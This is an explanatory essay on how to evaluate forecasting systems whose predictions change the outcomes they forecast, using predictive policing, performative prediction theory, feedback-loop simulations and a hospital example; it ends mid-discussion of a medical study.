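# Evaluating forecasting systems whose predictions change the behavior they forecast

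## Why acting on a forecast changes its accuracy record

Police forces, environmental inspectorates and wildlife services have too few staff to cover their whole area, so some of them use statistical forecasts to decide where to go. A forecast might rank city blocks by the chance of a burglary next week, or parts of a park by the chance that poachers will set snares there. People usually grade a forecast by comparing it with what happened. This works well for weather, because publishing a forecast doesn't change the weather, but it works badly for enforcement, where acting on a forecast can change the outcome. If a patrol keeps burglars away from a block that was forecast to be dangerous, the forecast is graded as wrong because no burglary occurred.

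Machine-learning researchers call such a forecast a performative prediction, meaning one that changes the distribution of the outcomes it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the idea its present name and mathematical form. Crime was among its first examples. Predictions of where crime will happen influence where police patrol, and the patrols may deter the crime. An evaluator of such a system has to separate the effects that its accuracy record combines, chiefly how dangerous the flagged places would have been without patrols and what the patrols changed.

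### From forecast to patrol to record

A police force might divide its city into a grid and calculate the chance of a burglary in each cell every week. Commanders then send patrols to the cells with the highest figures. Some would-be burglars see the patrols and give up, while others wait a week or try another neighborhood. Victims report some of the burglaries that still happen, and officers write up some of those reports. Officers on patrol may also come across offenses that nobody would have reported, so the recorded count can rise in a patrolled cell while the true count falls. Analysts score the forecasts against these records and later retrain the model on newer data from weeks when the patrols were out.

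*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, classifies these feedback loops in a way that closely fits the police case. In an outcome feedback loop, a decision changes the event that later enters the training data, as when a patrol deters a burglary. In a model feedback loop, earlier predictions determine which data people collect, as when officers record more offenses where they were sent. In an adversarial loop, people learn how the model treats them and change their behavior in response. All of these loops can occur in one city at once, and they distort the accuracy record in different directions, since deterrence makes a sound forecast look too high and extra recording can make a poor one look accurate.

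The same review contrasts two hospital models. One estimates which patients are likely to be readmitted soon after discharge. A high score can lead to follow-up care that keeps the patient well, so the prediction fails because somebody acted on it. The other estimates the chance of death. Doctors who see a high figure may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted. Fybish and Susnjak call the readmission forecast self-negating and the mortality forecast self-fulfilling. A police force that sends patrols to prevent burglary wants its forecasts to be self-negating. Errors in its record are then partly a sign that the patrols are working, which makes the record hard to use as a measure of the forecasts' performance.

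### Which systems forecast, and which detect

R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a July 2026 overview, traces the American use of the term "predictive policing" to the late 2000s, when Los Angeles police chief William Bratton began working with federal officials on crime forecasting. The overview repeats the RAND Corporation's 2013 classification, which covered methods for predicting where and when crimes will occur, who will offend and who will become a victim, as well as methods for identifying who committed past crimes. R Street Institute points out that identifying a past offender is more an aid to investigation than a forecast.

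Forecasting and detection systems are both in use in 2026, and their names do not always distinguish them. In Britain, SPRITE+ Hub's *Policing and AI* lists crime hotspot prediction among current police pilots and applications. In the United States, Cox (2026), in *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits*, revealed that the Border Patrol runs "Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams" in at least two regions. The teams study financial activity and other data and pass tips to local police, who find a reason to stop the driver. In the case Cox describes, Montana officers told a man that his license plate was partly obstructed. They charged him with driving under the influence, and he later faced a charge over marijuana in his car. Despite their name, these teams mostly do detection, looking for people who may already have broken the law. Brazil's satellite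 alerts, which point inspectors to recently cleared forest, are also detection.

The difference between detecting a current offense and forecasting a future one determines how evaluators can score the system. A tip that a car is carrying drugs is already true or false before an officer stops the car. Evaluators can therefore grade tips by what the searches find, though the misses stay unknown because nobody searches the cars that analysts passed over. Outsiders cannot do even this much for the Border Patrol teams. According to EPIC's *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*, the agency has refused to say how it got the financial records. When police respond to a forecast of next week's burglary, however, they can still prevent the burglary. Detection systems may also deter future offenses, and that effect needs its own evaluation, but it does not make a correct detection false.

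### A correct forecast that looks twice too high

A hypothetical city shows how large the distortion can be. It has 1,000 cells, and no cell has more than one burglary in a week. The forecaster flags 100 cells at a weekly risk of 30% and gives the other 900 a risk of 5%. Both figures are exactly right if nobody acts on them. Without patrols, the expected weekly total is therefore 75 burglaries, with 30 (40%) in the flagged cells and 45 elsewhere.

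Now the police patrol all the flagged cells, which halves burglary there. We also assume that no burglar moves to another cell and that the police record every burglary. Burglaries fall from 30 to 15 in the flagged cells and from 75 to 60 across the city, which is a good result. The flagged cells' share of burglaries drops from 40% to 25%. An analyst who checks the forecast against the records finds a predicted rate of 30% and an actual rate of 15%. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap. If the cells are independent and the true rate is 30%, the weekly count in 100 cells is usually within about five of 30, so even one week at 15 would seem to be strong evidence against the forecast.

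The Brier score, the standard grade for probability forecasts, leads to the same conclusion. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 when a burglary occurs and 0.09 when none does. With burglaries in 15% of the patrolled cells, its average score is 0.15 × 0.49 + 0.85 × 0.09 = 0.15. A 15% forecast would have averaged 0.1275, a better score, even though 15% is the wrong estimate of the burglary risk in these cells without patrols.

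The Brier score can also mislead in the other direction. Without patrols, the correct 30% forecast has an expected loss of 0.21, because an event with a 30% chance is harder to predict than one with a 15% chance. Once the patrols start, its expected loss falls to 0.15. An analyst who compared only this year's score with last year's would report that the forecasts had become more accurate, while another who looked at the share of burglaries in flagged cells would report that they had become less accurate. The forecasts did not change, but deployed accuracy, meaning how well forecasts match recorded events after enforcement has responded to them, improved on one measure and worsened on the other because burglary fell.

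The analysts might respond by correcting the forecast for the flagged cells to 15%, which is right as long as the patrols continue. But if a commander thinks the risk there is 15% even without patrols and sends the officers elsewhere, burglary goes back to 30%.

### What would have happened otherwise

Statisticians use potential outcomes to distinguish the two meanings of "risk". For each cell and week, Y(0) is the outcome if no patrol comes and Y(1) is the outcome if one does, with 1 meaning a burglary and 0 none. Only one of the two happens, so if a patrol came, the records contain Y(1), and Y(0) is an unobserved counterfactual. The untreated risk of a cell is the chance that Y(0) equals 1. The average preventive effect of a patrol there is that chance minus the chance that Y(1) equals 1.

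In the invented city the untreated risk of a flagged cell is 30%, its risk with a patrol is 15%, and the patrol prevents 0.15 burglaries a week. The forecaster predicted Y(0), and the analyst graded the prediction against Y(1). (The notation quietly assumes that a patrol in one cell leaves the other cells alone. Where burglars move next door, a cell's outcome depends on where all the patrols are, and the bookkeeping gets harder.)

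With this in hand, one can separate the claims that people tend to run together when they call a forecasting system accurate:

- The forecast states untreated risk correctly. In cells marked 30%, Y(0) would equal 1 about 30% of the time.
- Acting on the forecast reduces total harm. The city has fewer burglaries with these patrols than it would have without them.
- The forecast directs action better than existing practice. The same number of patrols prevents more burglary when it follows the forecast than when it follows whatever commanders used before.

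An accuracy figure from patrolled weeks can't show whether the forecast was right or whether the patrols worked. Suppose an evaluator knows only that the forecast was 30% and that burglary occurred in 15% of the 100 cells flagged each week. The forecast may have been right, with the patrols preventing 15 burglaries a week. It may have been double the true risk, with the patrols having no effect. Or the risk without patrols could have been 45%, in which case the forecast was too low and the patrols prevented 30 burglaries a week. All three cases produce the same 15 recorded burglaries a week and the same Brier loss of 0.15.

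One of these claims can be true when the others are false. A forecast can be exactly right about untreated risk even if the patrols have no effect. It can also be badly wrong about the level of risk and still be useful, because the police would patrol the same places if the forecaster had put the flagged cells at 60%.

The comparison with existing practice is the easiest to forget, and it can greatly reduce the credit a forecast deserves. Suppose that experienced officers, working from memory and a wall map, would have picked 80 of the forecast's 100 cells, plus 20 ordinary ones, and that a patrol halves burglary wherever it goes. Their choice prevents 80 × 0.15 + 20 × 0.025 = 12.5 burglaries a week. Patrolling the forecast's 100 cells prevents 15, of which only 2.5 are due to the forecast.

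### The most dangerous place and the most useful patrol

The usual case for forecasting, as the R Street Institute gives it, is that a few places and people account for much of the crime, so a police force can use its data to identify where crime is likely and concentrate its officers there. This argument holds only if patrols prevent the most crime where the risk is highest. That is true if a patrol removes the same fraction of burglary everywhere, as in the invented city, but often there is no reason to expect it to.

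In one cell, the untreated risk of burglary is 30%, and a patrol lowers it only to 27% because burglars get in from a back alley that officers in a passing car cannot see. In another, the untreated risk is 12%, and a patrol lowers it to 6% because burglars come in from the street. A patrol reduces the risk by twice as much in the second cell, but a force that ranks cells by risk will choose the first every week.

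Its accuracy record will also look very good. The forecast for the alley was 30% and the recorded rate is 27%, a gap few analysts would investigate. If the other cell had been patrolled, its recorded rate would have been 6%, half the 12% forecast. Judged by deployed accuracy, the best forecasts are for places where enforcement makes no difference. To place its patrols well, a force needs to estimate the difference between Y(0) and Y(1) in each cell, and a risk forecast estimates at most one of the two.

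### Prophecies that defeat themselves

Social scientists argued about this problem for decades before machine-learning researchers took it up. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts how the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. He reasoned that any forecast with enough authority would cause economic activity that altered the outcome.

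The sociologist Robert Merton gave the best-known account twenty years later. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a sound bank that fails in 1932 because a rumor of its insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money. Merton noted that predictions about people can become part of the situation they describe, unlike predictions about Halley's comet, which have no influence on its orbit. He worried most that the prophet would then cite the collapse as proof of having been right all along, which he called a "reign of error." He gave the opposite case, deterrence, only a footnote, under the name "suicidal prophecy," meaning a prediction that changes behavior in a way that keeps it from coming true. People then dismiss a sound warning because their response to it prevented the predicted outcome.

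In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) asked whether a forecaster could allow for the reaction to a price forecast and publish a figure that still comes true. Herbert Simon asked the same question that year about elections, where a published forecast may draw voters toward the leader or the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which may. If R(p) is the outcome when the forecaster publishes p, a public prediction comes true when R(p) = p. When outcomes and predictions both lie between 0 and 1 and R is continuous, such a p must exist, because an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where R(p) = p.

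In the invented city, that solution can lead to more burglary. If the only change is that patrol hours in the flagged cells rise with the published figure, so that each extra percentage point of forecast risk lowers the burglary rate by half a point, then R(p) = 0.30 − 0.5p. Publishing 30% brings burglary down to 15%, as before. Publishing 20% brings it down to exactly 20%, so 20% is the forecast that comes true. But if the aim is to stop burglary, 20% is the worse forecast to publish, because the flagged cells then have 20 burglaries a week instead of 15.

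It also matters whether the response to a forecast is continuous. Suppose instead that the police patrol the flagged cells only if the forecast is 20% or more. A forecast at or above that cutoff leads to burglary at 15%, and one below it leads to 30%, so no single published figure comes true. Real departments do use cutoffs, so this problem has practical relevance. The economist J. S. Jordan found a different limit in *On the predictability of economic events* (1980), showing that even in well-behaved model economies a correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

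### The formal version: stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues extended the idea from a single published number to a model that issues a forecast for every person or place. The model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that determine its predictions. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace that distribution with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of features and outcomes that results when people act on the model with parameters θ. In the city, a feature might be a cell's burglary history, and the outcome is whether the cell has a burglary this week. If the police used a different model, they would send patrols to different places, so D(θ) would be different too.

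A loss function ℓ, such as the squared error in the Brier score, grades each forecast. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice in this formula, once in the loss and once in the distribution that generates the data, so "best model" can mean two things. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the stable model's own use produced. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk when each candidate is graded on the data that its own use would produce.

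The flagged cells with R(p) = 0.30 − 0.5p make a small example, in which the model is just the one published figure.

| Published forecast | Burglary rate that follows | Expected Brier loss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 0.1500 | Equals the untreated risk |
| 27.5% | 16.25% | 0.1488 | Performatively optimal |
| 20% | 20% | 0.1600 | Performatively stable |

The stable forecast is the only one of these that matches the record, and it has both the worst Brier loss and the most burglary. The analysts keep it because they only see data from weeks in which they published 20%, and 20% fits those weeks best. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data at hand never contradict the model. The optimal forecast is higher and has a lower loss because it brings more patrols, which make burglary rarer and therefore easier to forecast. Raising the forecast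 helps until the added loss from overstating the risk exceeds the gain from predictability.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of lowering performative risk. Learning fits the current data better, and steering moves the data to where the model's loss is smaller. In the example, going from 20% to 27.5% is all steering, because 27.5% fits the existing data worse, with a loss of about 0.166 instead of 0.160.

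Untreated risk is neither the stable nor the optimal forecast here. This also holds when the police simply patrol the 100 highest-ranked cells regardless of the exact figures, because 15% is then both stable and optimal while the untreated risk is still 30%. Finding the untreated risk within the formalism would require the distribution for a model that sends no patrols. Perdomo and colleagues note that, in causal inference terms, D(θ) can be seen as an interventional distribution, the one that results from setting the model to θ by hand. Data collected while a model is in use come from that model's distribution and give little information about the others.

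### Where the theory stands

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) survey the work that followed in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. They report that, in general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other, though under certain assumptions about the loss and the distribution map a stable model comes close to the optimum. Whether repeated retraining ever reaches a stable model depends on how sharply the data change in response to the model. They also stress that stability is easier to check than optimality. Analysts can use the data a model produced to verify that it is stable. To verify that it is optimal, they would need to know how every alternative would have performed on the data that alternative would have produced, which for a police force means running patrols by models it never adopted.

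The basic theory also assumes that the environment has no memory, so people respond to each model as if it were the first ever deployed. Burglars who have watched patrols for a year presumably respond differently from burglars in the first week, and Kehrenberg and colleagues cover extensions that allow for this. An evaluator should treat the basic results as a guide to what can go wrong and be cautious about applying them to a real city.

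*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives a more complete answer to the old question of whether valid public predictions exist. It proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however the predictions influence outcomes, even if a tiny change in the forecast makes them jump. Predictions are calibrated if, for example, the event happens in 20% of the cases given a probability of 20%. The proof allows the forecaster to randomize. Under the police rule with the 20% cutoff, a forecaster could publish slightly over 20% in two weeks out of three and slightly under 20% in the third. The burglary rate and the forecast would then both average 20%, but an analyst who separated the weeks with patrols from those without would find the forecast wrong in both groups. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees calibration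 only relative to a chosen collection of tests.

Perdomo's other result is that predictions can pass every calibration test and still explain none of the variation in outcomes, so calibration does not prove that a forecast is good. In an extreme case, an event's probability always equals whatever the forecaster publishes. A forecaster who always says 50% is then perfectly calibrated but gives no information, and has the worst possible expected loss, 0.25. One who says 0% or 100% is also calibrated, and is never wrong.

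Fybish and Susnjak describe two positions on handling a prediction's influence that the philosopher of science Donal Khosrowi contrasts. On the mitigation view, forecasters should model the response to their predictions and correct for it. On the appraisal view, the influence of a prediction can be beneficial and worth using. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, since correcting for the influence may lose its benefits, and embracing it may let the forecaster's values undermine the model's credibility. For enforcement, the mitigation view seems plainly wrong if it means publishing the figure that will come true, because in the city above that choice leads to five more burglaries a week.

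Kehrenberg and colleagues make a more useful suggestion about bank loans. A high default forecast leads the bank to charge more interest, which makes default more likely. They propose that the bank could forecast default conditional on the interest rate, so that the prediction includes the effect of the bank's own decision. Police could similarly publish two figures for each cell, 30% without a patrol and 15% with one. A commander could use the gap between them to see where an officer would do some good. The force can test the 15% against ordinary records from patrolled weeks. To test the 30%, it needs weeks in which nobody acted on the forecast, and it has to arrange those on purpose. One way is a silent test, in which analysts make and score forecasts but withhold them from anyone who could respond.

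## Checking what the outcome data record before scoring or retraining

A silent test, like any other, compares forecasts with records, so analysts first have to find out how events get recorded. In the invented city the police recorded every burglary, but real police forces do not. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) conclude that software trained on police data is "predicting future policing, not future crime," because officers record more crime where they spend their time and residents' reporting varies with how far they trust the police.

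### Two errors that can cancel out

Extra detection in flagged places makes a forecast look right and deterrence makes it look wrong, so the two errors can cancel out. Suppose that victims in the city's 100 flagged cells report 40% of burglaries. Without patrols, there are 30 burglaries a week and 12 records. Patrols halve burglaries to 15, of which victims report 6. The officers also notice forced doors on garages and empty houses whose owners never call, and they write up 6 of the 9 unreported burglaries, which brings the weekly total back to 12. An analyst who looks only at the total will conclude that the patrols did nothing, although they prevented 15 burglaries a week. A forecast of 12% for each cell would fit the records from before and after the patrols began but would be far below the 30% risk without patrols.

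The analyst can find the error by splitting the records by source. Victim reports fell from 12 to 6, which matches the true halving, while officers' discoveries rose from 0 to 6. This method works whenever residents report the same share of burglaries with and without patrols. The change in reports then measures the change in burglary, and any rise in discoveries comes from officers finding a larger share of the burglaries that occur.

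| Outcome | Who creates the record | Effect of extra patrols if the true amount of harm stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests, fines, drug offenses | Officers | Rises |
| Victim reports | Victims | Little change, unless patrols affect willingness to report |
| Victim surveys | Interviewers | No change |
| Independent imagery | Image analysts | No change |

If arrests rise in patrolled cells while victim reports fall, the extra arrests mostly reflect detection, and the patrols are probably deterring crime. If both fall by about the same fraction, the patrols are mostly deterring crime and adding little detection. Drug possession usually has no victim to report it, so arrest data alone can't separate detection from deterrence. Deforestation is easier to measure independently, because satellites can photograph land that no inspector visits. Brazil measures each year's clearing with a different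 system from the one that alerts inspectors.

Victim reports can mislead too. An officer may find a break-in before the owner does, and the owner then has no reason to call, so reports fall even when no crime was deterred. A survey avoids this problem because interviewers ask people what happened to them. But Lum and Isaac warn that the American victimization survey gives national estimates and provides little information about any one neighborhood. A city that wants local figures has to pay for its own survey, as researchers did in Bogotá.

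Reporting also differs between neighborhoods. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which Akpinar and colleagues generated artificial crime data for Bogotá and deleted some of it to match each district's reporting rate. Models trained on the remaining data predicted fewer hotspots in districts where people report less, whatever the actual crime rate. If the difference in reporting is steady, it has little effect on a comparison of the same cells before and after patrols, because it affects both periods equally. But it distorts any ranking of cells against each other, including a forecast.

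### How patrols come to follow old records

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies the detection error in a model simple enough to solve. One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for every recorded crime in A and a black ball for every one in B. Each day, the color of a randomly drawn ball determines which area the officer visits. The ball then goes back in the urn, along with another of the same color if the officer found a crime. The share of red balls is both the forecast for A and the chance that the officer goes there the next day.

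The assumptions favor the software, because an officer who visits an area finds crime at its true rate, without prejudice or error. The only defect in the data is that they omit crime in the area the officer doesn't visit.

That defect alone can keep patrols uneven even if the two areas have the same crime rate. In that case, the long-run share of patrols in A is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each color, every split between the areas is equally likely. With 609 and 379 balls, the draw will almost certainly be close to 62%, so the officer keeps going more often to the area with more old records. More data do not correct the mistake, because the old records determine how often the officer collects data in each area.

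If the rates differ even slightly, all patrols eventually go to one area. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, the chance of finding a crime is 10% in A and 11% in B. When the urn is evenly split, the next ball added comes from B with probability 0.11/(0.10 + 0.11), or 52.4%. When B has 90% of the balls, that probability is 90.8%. B's share of new balls is always larger than its current share of the urn, so its share of the urn climbs toward 100%.

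At such similar rates, this drift is extremely slow. If each area starts with one ball and the balls accumulate at their average rates, B needs about 31 billion records before it gets 90% of the patrols. For areas this alike, the starting records and early luck matter much more than the eventual limit. The drift is faster when the rates are further apart and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn on estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, with 3.69 incidents a day in the busiest area and 2.82 in the next. Each ball had a 1% chance of being removed per round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn converged on sending every patrol to the busiest area, which should have received 56.7% of them.

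### What citizen reports change

Residents' calls reach the police from both areas, wherever the officer is. If w is the weight on officers' discoveries and 1 − w the weight on reports, and both occur at the true rates λ<sub>A</sub> and λ<sub>B</sub>, the long-run share x of patrols in A satisfies

x = λ<sub>A</sub>(wx + 1 − w) / [λ<sub>A</sub>(wx + 1 − w) + λ<sub>B</sub>(w(1 − x) + 1 − w)].

The right-hand side is A's share of new records when A gets a share x of the patrols. With reports alone (w = 0), x is the correct share, λ<sub>A</sub>/(λ<sub>A</sub> + λ<sub>B</sub>). With equal weights and the two Oakland rates, x is about 60%, while the correct share is 56.7%.

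In this model, residents' reports remove most of the runaway feedback and leave an error of about three percentage points. Ensign and colleagues stress that some of the feedback remains, but evaluators should care about how much. A burglary forecast that relies mainly on victims' calls is much less exposed to it than a drug forecast that relies on arrests. The 60% figure assumes that residents of both areas report crime at the true rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real reporting is noisy and uneven, which might stop their solutions from working.

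### How the proposed correction works

The correction discards discovered incidents from each area in proportion to how often the police go there. Suppose the officer spends 900 of 1,000 days in A and 100 in B, and finds a crime on 10% of the days in each. That gives 90 records from A and 10 from B, even though the areas are equally dangerous. Dropping 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B leaves 9 from each.

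In the urn, this means drawing a second ball after each discovery and adding the new one only if the two colors differ. Survey statisticians similarly weight each response by the inverse of its chance of being in the sample. Here they would divide 90 by 0.9 and 10 by 0.1, get 100 for both, and discard nothing. Citizen reports don't need to be thinned, because they don't depend on where the officer went.

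Analysts can apply the correction to the data that commercial software takes in, without changing the software itself. Ensign and colleagues tried this on the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to American police forces. They simulated a year 300 times, retraining the algorithm each day on the previous 180 days of records. Without the correction, the forecasts varied widely between runs and did not converge on the right shares. The corrected forecasts were still noisy, but they fluctuated around the right shares.

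A police force needs a log of patrol time in every cell to make this correction, and it can't correct the records for a cell that officers never visit. Officers discover incidents only when they are present, so if patrols deter crime, the corrected records estimate the rate with a patrol, Y(1), rather than the untreated risk.

### Oakland: the simulation that started the argument

Ensign and colleagues built on the 2016 simulation by Lum and Isaac, who had asked what would happen if Oakland's police used PredPol's algorithm to look for drug crime. The algorithm borrows from earthquake science. Its estimate of the crime rate in place r at time t is

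λ<sub>r</sub>(t) = μ<sub>r</sub> + Σ θω e<sup>−ω(t − t<sub>i</sub>)</sup>,

where μ<sub>r</sub> is the place's background rate and the sum runs over past crimes there, at times t<sub>i</sub>. Each crime raises the forecast for a while, like an earthquake followed by aftershocks. The size of the rise depends on θ, and ω sets how quickly it fades. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) relays an explanation of why this works better for earthquakes: seismographs are everywhere, so every earthquake gets into the data.

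To estimate drug use without relying on police data, Lum and Isaac combined an artificial population matching Oakland's demographics with the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. In the data that Ensign and colleagues later took from this work, the area with the most records had 609 incidents and a randomly chosen one had 7, a ratio of 87 to 1, while estimated daily drug use differed by a factor of only 1.6.

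Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and found that it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. This first run included no feedback, because it assumed that extra patrols find no extra crime. In a second run, they raised the number of observed crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police and fed those crimes back into the data. The gap between the forecasts for targeted places and those for other places then kept growing.

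A household survey shows where drug users live, but drug crimes may happen elsewhere. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* responds that about 65% of the Oakland incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to occur near home. It also correctly notes that the feedback result does not require accurate drug-use estimates, but the result does require the 20% figure, which Lum and Isaac chose and did not measure. The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not examine any predictions PredPol had issued. Drug possession is also close to a worst case, because nearly all of its records depend on officers. The Oakland figures are strong evidence that drug arrests are a poor measure of drug use, but much weaker evidence about forecasts of burglary.

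### Baltimore: a larger simulation with mixed results

Semsar and colleagues used Baltimore's public crime records to compare PredPol's algorithm with hot spots policing, an older practice that sends officers where recent crimes cluster. They modeled hot spots policing with a smoothed map of past crimes, which covered the last month in one version and at least a year in another. They simulated 300 days starting on January 1, 2019, and averaged 20 runs in each of eight settings. The settings combined 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and a 0% or 40% chance that somebody reports a crime. A single officer in a neighborhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, so two officers detected 75% of crimes and three detected 87.5%. The next day's forecast used the crimes that were detected or reported.

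PredPol detected the largest share of crimes, on average, in seven of the eight settings, but by the last day the year-long map was ahead in six. PredPol also had the smallest racial gap in police presence in five settings, or six if one divides each neighborhood's share of police by its share of crime. But its allocation across neighborhoods became more unequal over time in all eight, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the year-long one. The direction of the racial bias depended on the data, as PredPol's patrols drifted toward Black neighborhoods with aggravated assaults but toward white ones in most settings with all crimes.

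This is useful evidence against two common assumptions, that a human-readable hotspot map avoids feedback and that feedback always harms the same group. The numbers are weaker evidence because Semsar and colleagues treat Baltimore's records as if they contained every crime, apply one reporting rate to the whole city, and assume that detection depends only on how many officers are present. They also measure accuracy as the share of crimes that officers detect, which gives a force no credit for preventing crimes.

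Simulations can show what could happen under their assumptions, but not what happened in a real city. None of these three simulations allows patrols to prevent crime, so they all include the error that makes forecasts look right but omit the one that makes them look wrong. To learn which error is larger in a real police force's data, an evaluator still has to compare officers' records with independent ones.

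### Retraining can make a good patrol disappear

Deterrence produces a different loop, in which retraining alternately stops and restarts the patrols. In the city where the police record everything, suppose they patrol every cell with a forecast above 20%. The 100 dangerous cells start at 30%, so the police patrol them, and the recorded burglary rate falls to 15%. When analysts retrain the model on those weeks, its forecast drops to 15% and the patrols stop. Burglary then goes back to 30%, and the next model flags the cells again.

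If the phases with and without patrols last equally long, these cells average 22.5 burglaries a week, compared with 15 under steady patrols. This happens even though every model in the cycle accurately summarizes its training data.

Training on a longer history only partly solves the problem. If the forecast is the average of all past weeks, the police patrol whenever that average is above 20% and stop when it falls below. The average therefore hovers around 20%, which requires patrols in two weeks out of three. The cells then average 20 burglaries a week, still five more than with steady patrols. A better solution is to record which weeks had patrols and estimate separate burglary rates for weeks with and without them.

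### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved a condition under which such cycles die out. Each round of retraining chooses the parameters that minimize the average loss on data produced by the previous model. The process converges on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the model changes. If two models' parameters differ by some distance, the distributions they produce differ by at most ε times that distance. Perdomo and colleagues measure the difference between distributions by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability. γ describes how strongly the loss curves upward around its minimum. When γ is large, the loss rises quickly as the parameters move away from the best model. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the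 parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks when that ratio is below one.

For a single published probability and the squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. In the earlier example where burglary responds smoothly to the forecast, R(p) = 0.30 − 0.5p, so ε = 0.5. Retraining gives forecasts of 30%, 15%, 22.5%, 18.75%, 20.6% and so on, and the distance from 20% halves every time. With the 20% cutoff, a tiny change in the forecast can move burglary from 15% to 30%. No finite ε covers a jump like that, and the cycle continues. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

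When the condition fails, retraining may still settle, but Kehrenberg and colleagues note that this is not guaranteed. The condition is easier to meet if some of the data do not react to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if a share of at least α never reacts, the limit rises to γ/[(1 − α)β], so it doubles when half the data are unaffected. This does not help a police model that estimates each cell separately. In the invented city, 90% of cells get no patrols, but the flagged cells still react fully.

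Retraining can settle on a bad result. The smooth example settles at 20%, which allows more burglary than publishing 30% would. Detection can lead to an equally bad result when higher forecasts raise the recorded rate. Suppose an area's recorded drug offense rate is 10% without patrols, and each percentage point in the forecast adds half a point to it because officers look harder. Retraining then moves the forecast from 10% to 15%, then to 17.5%, and eventually it settles at 20%. That forecast matches the records perfectly, but it is twice the recorded rate without patrols even though drug use has not changed.

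Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model lies within a distance of 2Lε/γ of the model with the lowest performative risk, where L limits how much the loss changes with the data. In the burglary example, this bound allows a gap of 50 percentage points, while the actual gap is 7.5 points. More importantly, the theorem concerns prediction error, not the number of burglaries.

### Learning from data that predictions have altered

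The convergence results mostly assume that analysts see the whole population, but in practice they train on a sample. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a model can generalize when its predictions have already changed that sample, and derives upper bounds on the extra error. One part of the bound is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Another part increases with m/n, the share of the sample that changed in response to predictions, so collecting more data reduces it only if that share also falls. This part also increases with each round of retraining, exponentially if the responses are strong enough.

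The model fitted before any deployment therefore has the tightest guarantee, which is a good reason to keep a copy and score it alongside its successors. It may not be the most accurate, because cities change for reasons unrelated to forecasts and the bounds describe the worst case. In that case, the sampled units behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks best on the sample analysts use to check it. Later samples are still useful for estimating how many units respond to the predictions.

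In an illustration using German employment records, 1,816 of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs in 2012, or 3%, had changed in at least one recorded feature 14 days later. The records contain no predictions, so Rodemann and colleagues treat these changes as if they were responses to predictions. They calculate, with 95% confidence, that a retrained model's error on the original population would exceed its training error by at most 0.30 on the logarithmic loss. Sampling accounts for 0.01 of this and the 3% who changed for 0.29. A forecaster who always says 50% has a loss of 0.69, so 0.30 is a wide margin. A bound of this kind would give little reassurance to a police force that patrols a tenth of its cells, a larger share than the 3% who changed here.

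### Accurate models that harm patients

A medical example shows how a model can stay accurate while making outcomes worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth, then treats only the patients with good predicted survival, whose tumors grow slowly. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients whom radiotherapy was helping.

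Suppose, for example, that half of 100 patients have slow-growing tumors, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of the other half, 40% survive with radiotherapy and 20% without it. The new policy reduces the number of survivors from 50 to 40. The AUC, a common accuracy measure, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the patients with poor forecasts now survive less often.

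van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in AUC means harm and when it means benefit. The answer depends on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now.

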